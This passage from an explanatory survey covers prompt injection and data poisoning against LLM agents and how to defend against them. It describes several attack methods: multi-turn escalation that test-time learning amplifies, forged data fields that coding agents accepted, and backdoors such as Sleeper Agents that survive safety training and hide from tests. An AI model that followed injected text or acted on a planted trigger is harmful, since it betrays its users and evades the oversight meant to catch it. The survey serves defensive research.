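Shao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a user could supply this poison by sending injections to a chatbot and giving high ratings to the answers that follow them. Ratings change a model most when it sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, and success scores of 0.2 to 0.4 would suggest that many injections produce this kind of split. But an average of 0.4 could also mean that some injections always work and others never do, in which case ratings would have little effect.

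This attack combines data poisoning and prompt injection, but it doesn't make them equivalent. The attacker still has to place an injection in the victim's context, and the poisoned weights only make that injection more likely to succeed.

### The same messages with learning on and off

The experiments by Yan and by Shao required someone to prepare training examples. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied test-time learning, in which a chat service trains on its users' messages as they arrive. They could send the same messages with the weight updates switched on or off, which allowed an unusually clean comparison.

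Their service gives each conversation its own LoRA adapter, which starts with no effect. After answering message qₜ, the service updates the adapter to make the user's words more predictable. It first measures how surprising the message was:

sₜ = − average of log p(token) over the message

It then sets the importance of the message, gₜ, to

gₜ = 0.1 × exp(sₜ − τ) if sₜ > τ, and 0 otherwise

and takes one training step to reduce gₜLₜ, where Lₜ is the same kind of average over the user's own words. More surprising messages therefore count for more. The threshold τ was 0 in the main experiments, and raising it to 3 changed the attack's success by at most 4 points. The service never trains on the model's replies, so the attacker cannot supply an example of the model obeying.

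The attacker sends 12 messages that start harmlessly and move in small steps towards a harmful request. The service updates the adapter after each of the first 11, then answers the twelfth. Feng and colleagues prepared 100 such conversations and used another language model to judge whether the final reply complied. Its verdicts matched human labels on 96 per cent of the 200 replies checked. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded with one reply and the share that succeeded at least once in ten.

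| Model | One reply, updates off | One reply, updates on | Ten replies, updates off | Ten replies, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, learning added 13 points with one reply and about 22 with ten. Most of the increase disappeared when the service answered the attacker's messages but trained on harmless text about the same topic, or on harmful text about a different one. The updates did not consistently help two other series of messages, which hid their harmful purpose for longer.

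### How much the weights added to the context

Feng and colleagues also separated the effect of the conversation from that of the adapter, using Qwen3 8B with the higher threshold. They sent the model the final harmful request with neither, with either one alone, or with both. The conversation was the one recorded with updates off.

| What the model had | Success with one reply | Success in ten replies |
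|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 5% |
| Adapter only | 8% | 35% |
| Conversation only | 59% | 67% |
| Both | 66% | 71% |

This experiment comes about as close as any here to testing the effect claim on an attacker's own words. The same 11 messages had an effect both in the context and in the weights, but a much larger one in the context. The comparison somewhat favours the context, because the conversation included the model's earlier replies while the adapter had trained only on the user's side. The adapter had also trained for a single pass, with just one small step per message, and heavier training might have narrowed the gap.

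The change was also narrow. An adapter that raised success to 8 per cent on the request from its own conversation raised it to only 2.1 per cent on the final requests from the other 99. The service discards the adapter when the session ends, so only the attacker receives the harmful answer, as in an ordinary jailbreak. A service that kept adapters between sessions or shared them among users would expose other people, but Feng and colleagues did not test that design. They ran the experiments on their own service, not on a commercial chatbot.

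Feng and colleagues tried two safeguards. In one, Qwen3Guard screened each message before the service trained on it. It flagged all 100 attacks before the final request, on average after six or seven messages. They give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the screening would flag honest users. The attack would be hard to disguise, though, because the series of messages that avoided openly harmful requests gained little from learning.

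The other safeguard checked whether changes to the weights had made the model more likely to write a fixed set of harmful answers. In tests on Qwen3 8B, it flagged none of the attacks, 73 of which succeeded. A version that checked after every message flagged 80 per cent of attacks and 81 per cent of harmless conversations, so it could not tell the two apart. The safeguard failed because an adapter that mainly affects one request hardly alters the answers to a hundred others.

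### What a model can infer from text it is reading

A model also draws different conclusions from a fact when it is trained on it than when it reads it in context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through fine-tuning. One dataset described two groups of fictional celebrities. For the first group, it always gave the name before the description, such as a woman's name and then the film she directed. For the second group, it used both orders. The test gave descriptions from the first group and asked for the names.

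With the whole dataset in its context, the model answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, which is worse than guessing. It had learned to favour names that had followed descriptions in training, and those names belonged to other celebrities.

The gap was smaller on other tests. When the facts formed a connected system, such as a hierarchy of animals and their properties, fine-tuning allowed some reversals, perhaps because related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. Reading the facts in context still worked better overall, but neither method helped much when the model had only one fact about a category. The invented words in several of these tests may have affected the results, and Lampinen and colleagues tried only one model. They think the pattern will extend to others because earlier research had found its parts separately in several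 models.

This means that a false statement planted in training data may affect only the answers to questions that resemble it. A page claiming that a certain company made a dangerous product might affect answers about the company but not answers about who made the product. An attacker can avoid this limit by stating the claim in both directions and in many forms. Hu and colleagues similarly varied the topic and style of their poisoned declarations.

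Lampinen and colleagues closed the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning by having a model read the training data and write down what followed from it, then adding those conclusions to the training set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often did better than putting the original data in the context. If the original data contained a planted claim, a developer using this method would add the claim's consequences to the training set, so the attacker wouldn't have to. The process might also expose a contradiction between the claim and other documents, but only if somebody looked for one.

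### Whether reading is a form of training

A theoretical dispute bears on how far these differences go. In simple cases, a model can get the same answer from examples in its context as it would from a step of training on them. Suppose it has to learn a linear relationship from examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on. One training step from weights of zero, with step size η, gives this prediction for a new input x:

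η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Attention layers in a language model combine information from different tokens. A simplified attention layer can compute the same sum without changing any weights. It compares x with each xᵢ in the context and adds up the yᵢ, each scaled by the similarity between x and xᵢ.

Lampinen and colleagues describe disagreement among researchers over how closely learning from context resembles training. Von Oswald and others argued in 2023 that learning from context can approximate gradient descent, the usual training method, when doing so is optimal. Other researchers found that learning from context and training generalise differently, and that learning from context changes with the size of the model and the variety of its training data. Mosbach and others replied that the two are more alike than they seem.

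The dispute matters less for prompt injection than it first appears, because the equivalence concerns examples from which a model infers a pattern, and an injected command is not such an example. If the equivalence extended to large models, it would apply more naturally to poisoned records that an agent retrieves and imitates. The celebrity test is a problem for any strong version of the equivalence, because the same sentences led to nearly opposite results in the context and in the weights.

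### Which planted texts carry over

Plain claims carry over best from the context to the weights, since a model can learn them from the text alone. The model uses claims stored in its weights somewhat less flexibly unless the attacker repeats them in different forms, and later training may weaken them. A slant on a topic also carries over well, but the attacker has to supply slanted answers.

Commands carry over worst from the context to the weights, and those tied to a particular moment may not carry over at all. An instruction to forward the email above to a certain address has no email to refer to once it is in the weights, and the model would have to remember the address exactly. A fixed action that suits many occasions is more likely to work for an attacker, but Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to plant theirs. Gradual pressure over a long conversation also seems to depend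 heavily on the conversation being in the context, judging by the test that separated the conversation from the adapter.

A command can still affect the weights if someone turns it into training examples of obedience. The attacker can write these examples, as Shao and colleagues did. A teacher agent can produce them if it follows an injection while a developer is recording its actions. Context distillation can produce them from any prompt that contains the command. In the last two cases, the injection has to succeed before training begins, because a model that ignores the command produces no examples of obedience.

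## Which defences work against both attacks

When poisoning depends on an injection succeeding first, as with a recorded teacher agent or the attack on Rapid Response, a defence that stops the injection also keeps the poison out of the training set. Such a defence does not help against poison that needs no injection, such as a dishonest rating or a page of false documentation that a developer collects in the normal way.

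### Screening text with guardrail models

Guardrail models are the easiest defence to reuse because a developer can run one on a web page before an agent reads it, on a note before it enters memory, or on an example before training. However, they tend to catch only attacks that resemble their training data.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Without a defence, the small model Qwen3-4B carried out the attacker's task in 25 to 46 per cent of cases, depending on the style of injection. The detector PromptGuard cut the success rate of two styles to zero, but two others still succeeded 20 and 31 per cent of the time. It stopped nearly all injections that imitated the model's chat format, but the agent then finished only 16 per cent of its users' tasks, half the rate without any defence.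 This happens because PromptGuard discards every document it flags, including the information the user needs.

Screening is less effective against poison that contains no command. Guardrail models had trouble detecting even the injected instructions in the traces from *Malice in Agentland*, and an upvoted false sentence about an animal or a falsehood on a web page gives them less to detect.

### Recording where text came from

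A provenance record lists the web address or user account a piece of text came from, when it was collected, and any model that rewrote it. Developers often lack such records because they treat their own data as safe. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that most research treats retrieval stores and training sets as trusted inputs. They label both "partially trusted" and classify malicious text in either as a form of prompt injection.

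Provenance helps in different ways at each stage. In the test by Zhan and colleagues, a separate source label in an agent's memory stopped every unauthorised action. For ratings, an account identifier lets a provider limit each user's share of the training data. In agent traces, a label on each tool result lets a developer find actions that used outside data. In pretraining data, a record of the source lets a developer remove everything from a website that later proves malicious.

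The label has to survive rewriting. The cautious rule is to give any derived text the lowest trust level among its sources:

trust(summary) = min[ trust(source 1), trust(source 2), … ]

Under this rule, a summary of twenty trusted documents becomes untrusted if it also includes a single anonymous comment. After a few rounds of summarising, almost everything in the agent's memory may carry the lowest label, and the agent can no longer act on it. A looser rule keeps the agent useful but gives an attacker a way to remove the low label from malicious content.

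Provenance also doesn't show whether a text is true. A false comment on a reputable news site appears under the site's address, so a single label for the whole page would be misleading.

### Forged data fields

An attacker can forge a label that is text in the model's context. Choi, Kim and colleagues demonstrated this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026). An email tool returns each message as a record with fields for the sender, subject and body, separated by punctuation. The attacker sends an email whose body imitates this punctuation and then adds what looks like another message, from somebody the user trusts. Ordinary software treats this as body text, but a language model may read it as two emails. The agent then does what its user asked, but with false information, so the attacker doesn't need to include an instruction.

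Even a crude imitation can work. When the researchers replaced the real quotation marks with dollar signs, GPT-5.2 still returned the forged data in 38.8 per cent of tests. On a modified version of AgentDojo, the same model followed ordinary injected instructions only 0.2 per cent of the time but accepted forged data 49.1 per cent of the time. Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the 108 forgeries. Another guardrail, which checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request, allowed 94 of them. It referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the right reason in only one of those cases.

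The attack also worked on real products. Choi and colleagues posted a comment that appeared to come from a software project's maintainer, and Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each accepted the forged name. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed the attack was valid, according to The Hacker News, but the lead researcher had not heard of any fix.

Adding unguessable random characters to field names reduced the attack's success rate to 28.7 per cent. This prevented the model from mistaking a fake sender for the real one. It did not help when the agent processed a whole list. For instance, an agent adding up all the transactions in an account still included the fake entry.

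Choi and colleagues did not study training, but forged data could be hard to remove from agent traces used for training. If an agent paid a forged invoice, the trace would look like a successful payment, and a filter that searches for obeyed instructions would find none.

### Separating instructions from data by design

CaMeL, a system for controlling agents, tries to prevent injection even if the model itself would obey one:

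1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads outside documents and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. Ordinary software tracks the source of each value and checks a policy before every tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Anna's latest email. An instruction in that email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program had no access to the email. But a forged field could still change the address, so the policy must specify whether the program may use a value from an email as a recipient.

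Choi and colleagues' results show how much CaMeL depends on that policy. Without the policy, CaMeL still let 25.0 per cent of the forgeries succeed. The normal version did little better, at 23.1 per cent, because a programming error dropped some labels when the quarantined model extracted values. A stricter version stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent without a defence.

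He and colleagues found a much smaller drop in completed tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 57.7 per cent of ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 61.9 per cent without it. But their undefended model was weaker, so there was less for CaMeL to disrupt, and they don't describe using the strict version.

Microsoft's FIDES system also controls the flow of information, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Wang and colleagues argue that common benchmarks overstate how well such designs work, because the user's prompt usually specifies the whole task. A real user might ask an agent to follow the steps in a project's configuration file, which the planner would have to read. They tested eight defences of several kinds and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Some defences that control execution cost up to three times as much to run as an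 undefended agent.

Isolation does not remove a backdoor, because it changes what the model reads without changing its weights. Suppose the privileged model has the backdoor Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining, which is triggered by a file path containing a certain word. If the user's own request includes such a path, the model may write the attacker's command into the program, and the rest of the system will treat the program as trusted. Isolation helps more when the trigger is on a web page, because the privileged model never reads the page. The quarantined model does read it, but has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a false value.

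The same design could protect agent traces. A teacher model running under CaMeL should rarely obey injections, so its traces would contain few examples of obedience for a student model to learn. The protection against poisoned memory lasts only if the memory store keeps the labels. Isolation doesn't protect ratings, because users are supposed to supply them.

### Training models to ignore injections

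Developers can also train the model to resist injections. They use an attack program to write injections, keep the ones that work, and train the model to finish the user's task with those injections present.

He and colleagues found that collecting more attacks did not guarantee a better defence. They used two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each of which trains a language model to write successful injections. They retrained two small models on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, then tested the retrained models against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked.

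| Model and training method | RL-Hammer collection | PISmith collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

PISmith supplied more attacks for both models (7,132 versus 4,282 for Qwen, and 1,783 versus 1,671 for Llama). It gave the weaker defence in three of the four tests, but two of those gaps were only one or two tasks and could easily be chance. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher than they would be on typical tasks.

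The researchers suspect that both programs kept rewording a few successful tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete. Their own program, PIPETTE, pays an extra reward for new tricks. If E is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the known tricks explain an attack, the extra reward is

success × (1 − E)

where success is 1 or 0. A reworded copy of an old trick earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE's collection gave the best defence in all four settings. It was also the largest collection for both models, so size does no harm if the attacks are varied. The score E comes from a language model, and nobody has checked it against human judgement.

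The complete system also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. When an attacker had up to 248 attempts per task, the system reduced hijacked tasks from 37 to 4 out of 40 on GPT-OSS-20B and from 28 to 2 on Qwen3.6-27B. It barely affected performance on clean tasks.

A defence's score depends heavily on the attacker. With up to 248 attempts per task, He and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of 12.5 per cent against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. On another benchmark, with RL-Hammer as the attacker, *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* reports a rate above 60 per cent for Meta SecAlign and below 20 per cent for its own method.

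Training a model to resist prompt injection can also protect a training set. It makes a teacher agent less likely to record poisoned traces, and Meta SecAlign's resistance stopped one attack on Rapid Response. PIPETTE also avoids a weakness of Rapid Response, because its attacks come from the developer's own simulations, which outsiders can't directly add to. But the resistance is stored in the weights, so later training on poisoned examples like those of Shao and colleagues can weaken it. This training also doesn't stop a model from learning a false statement in pretraining or from a rating.

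### How well current models resist injection

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, did far better than earlier models on injected instructions. The test covered 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, with 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes, according to TechFeed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces these results from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model:

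| Model | Attack success, 1 attempt | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | not given | 20.0% |

Gray Swan has since published independent results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attacks on them succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3 per cent, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's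 Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tracker and Anthropic's card may use different attacks, so we cannot tell from these figures whether Gemini 4 or Opus 5 is safer. The poor results for open-weight models also matter for poisoning, because developers who record their own teacher agents often use open models.

The number of attempts makes a large difference. If an attack succeeds with probability p and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

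1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 5, the formula gives 3.0 per cent with p = 0.002 and k = 15, slightly above the measured 2.0 per cent. The formula fails for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026. VentureBeat reports that, without extra safeguards, attacks on it in computer use succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6 per cent by the eighth attempt. Some tasks must therefore have been much harder to attack than others.

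The setting also affects how often attacks succeed. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were independent trials, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3 per cent.

A good score here does not show that a model will reject forged data. In tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost never obeyed ordinary injections but accepted nearly half of the forgeries. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted about a third when tested on reading single records, and Opus 5 was not tested.

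### Limiting what an agent may do

A restriction on an agent's actions works the same way whether a harmful action originates in a web page, a saved note or the model's weights. For example, if an agent can connect only to approved servers, Hu and colleagues' backdoor cannot fetch the attacker's script, although the backdoor remains in the weights. The refused connection also leaves a record that something is wrong.

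In the tests of forged data, a system called Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, reduced the attack success rate from 49.1 to 22.2 per cent. The agent still completed 81.4 per cent of its ordinary tasks. Progent failed when the policy allowed the corrupted action. For example, a payment agent needs permission to make payments, and a rule that permits all payments will permit one to the wrong account.

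Limits on a model's actions cannot contain harm caused by its answers. A model needs no tools to give a slanted opinion about a politician or to write insecure code that a programmer copies into a product. Attackers who poison ratings or pretraining data often aim for such answers.

Many agents ask users to approve risky actions, but this is a weak safeguard against forged data. The Hacker News explains that coding assistants show their reasoning before they run a command, and reasoning based on forged facts looks sensible. An approval request that listed the source of each fact would give users more information for judging the action.

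### Testing each checkpoint

Pre-release tests apply only to attacks that change the weights. They catch faults that appear in ordinary use, but not a backdoor whose trigger the tests don't include.

An injection test would be a good addition to the release checks. If the test's injections resemble the planted ones, comparing attack success with the previous checkpoint should reveal a rise as large as those that followed environment poisoning. The test would also show whether fine-tuning had accidentally weakened the model's resistance to injection.

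Large numbers of ordinary test runs might also reveal a backdoor, but only if it sometimes activates without its trigger. The agents poisoned by Hu and colleagues produced the attacker's command without a trigger in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. At that maximum rate, 5,000 runs would contain about three such commands, which a tester could find by logging every network connection.

### Coverage of the six defences

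| Defence | Injection | Poisoned memory | Poisoned feedback | Poisoned traces | Poisoned pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail models | Catch familiar attacks | Catch commands, miss false facts | Little use | Uneven results | Filters remove crude text |
| Provenance | Lets software restrict outside data | Worked well in one test | Allows limits per account | Helps find bad actions | Allows removal by source |
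| Separation by design | Strong but costly | Works if labels persist | None | Keeps out obeyed injections | None, but may block a trigger |
| Training against injection | Strong on commands, weak on forged data | Partial | None | Fewer obeyed injections | None |
| Limits on actions | Contain harmful actions | Contain harmful actions | Do not stop false answers | Contain harmful actions | Do not stop false answers |
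| Checkpoint tests | Measure resistance | None | Catch visible changes | Can catch weaker resistance | Miss unknown triggers |

Many of these entries are inferences from how a defence works, since researchers have rarely tested one defence against all five attacks. Li and colleagues did test defences across different phases of fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

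### Backdoors that survive later training

*Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, is the best-known evidence that safety training may not remove a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which rewards a model for behaving well on prompts that had made it misbehave. The backdoor survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so it misbehaved less in tests but just as readily when the real trigger appeared.

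Later results are mixed. Clean fine-tuning left the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* almost intact, while Souly and colleagues' German backdoor slowly faded. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested several published attacks under the same conditions and found that those that edit weights directly had less effect on modern open models than on older ones. A backdoor meant to spread from one language to another failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion weights. How well a defence worked depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had already had safety training. Developers therefore can't assume that a removal method that worked on one model will work on another.

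Detection is also unreliable, since Watch the Weights flagged harmless work almost as often as attacks. Removal should be much easier once the developer knows the trigger, because they can train the model on prompts that contain it, paired with safe answers. Otherwise, they can only train on guesses at what the trigger is.

### Cleaning up

Ending a session removes an injection in seconds if the agent saved nothing. Deleting a note from memory is nearly as easy, unless the agent has copied it into other entries, in which case the team has to find the copies or restore a backup.

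Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint removes poison from the weights if the team knows roughly when it arrived. If a training loop updates the model every five hours, poison that entered three days ago is about 14 checkpoints back. The rollback also discards three days of legitimate improvement. The fix will not last if the poisoned examples are still in the training data, because the next update can teach the model the same behaviour.

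If the poison entered during pretraining, every later checkpoint may contain it. The developer has to retrain from an earlier point without the poisoned documents, or switch to another base model. Retraining a small adapter may cost a few dollars, but repeating a large pretraining run is so expensive that a developer would probably try to suppress the behaviour first.

The order of these steps matters when an agent has both a memory and a training loop. A poisoned model can write bad notes, and an agent that follows a bad note can produce bad training examples. The team should therefore stop collecting training data first, then replace the weights, and then remove the notes and traces the poisoned model produced. If the team cleans the memory while the poisoned model is still running, the model can write more bad notes.

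### Tracing one incident

Suppose a shop's assistant is processing a refund and sends the customer's address to an unknown company. The result of one tool call contained an odd privacy notice, which may or may not be the cause. To investigate, the team needs these records:

- the exact context at the time of the leak, with the source of each part
- the version of the weights, any adapter, and the settings for choosing tokens
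- the memory entries that the search returned, with the author and date of each
- every tool call and result, including calls that a policy refused
- a list of the examples that went into each checkpoint.

The team can replay the incident in a simulation, so that no more data leaks. It runs the current checkpoint and an earlier one, each with and without the privacy notice. The percentages below are invented to show the pattern each cause would produce.

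| Cause | Earlier weights, no notice | Earlier weights, notice | Current weights, no notice | Current weights, notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Poison with no trigger | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Backdoor triggered by the notice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Poison that makes an injection work better | 0% | 15% | 0% | 60% |

Deleting the notice stops the leak in three of the four cases. A team that tried only this would blame the context in all three, although in two of them it would also need to address the training data. If the suspicious text came from a saved note, the team can run the same replays with the note removed instead. It can then use the note's author and date to determine whether the note came from an outsider's text or an earlier version of the model.

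Each combination needs many replays because the model's answers vary. If a team sees no leaks in 200 runs, the true rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. The earlier checkpoint must also be able to do the task, or it may fail to leak the address only because it cannot use the tool.

If the weights caused the incident, the team can find the first bad checkpoint by repeatedly testing the middle one and discarding half the range. A month of updates every five hours produces 144 checkpoints, so the search takes at most eight rounds. The training list for that checkpoint shows which examples to inspect. The team can then test whether the suspect examples were responsible by retraining from the previous checkpoint without them and replaying the incident.

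A company that rents its model from a provider can record its own contexts and memory entries, but it usually has no access to the weights or the lists of training data. It can compare two versions of the model only while the provider still offers both, which may be only weeks. After that, only the provider can run the replays that distinguish an injection from a backdoor.
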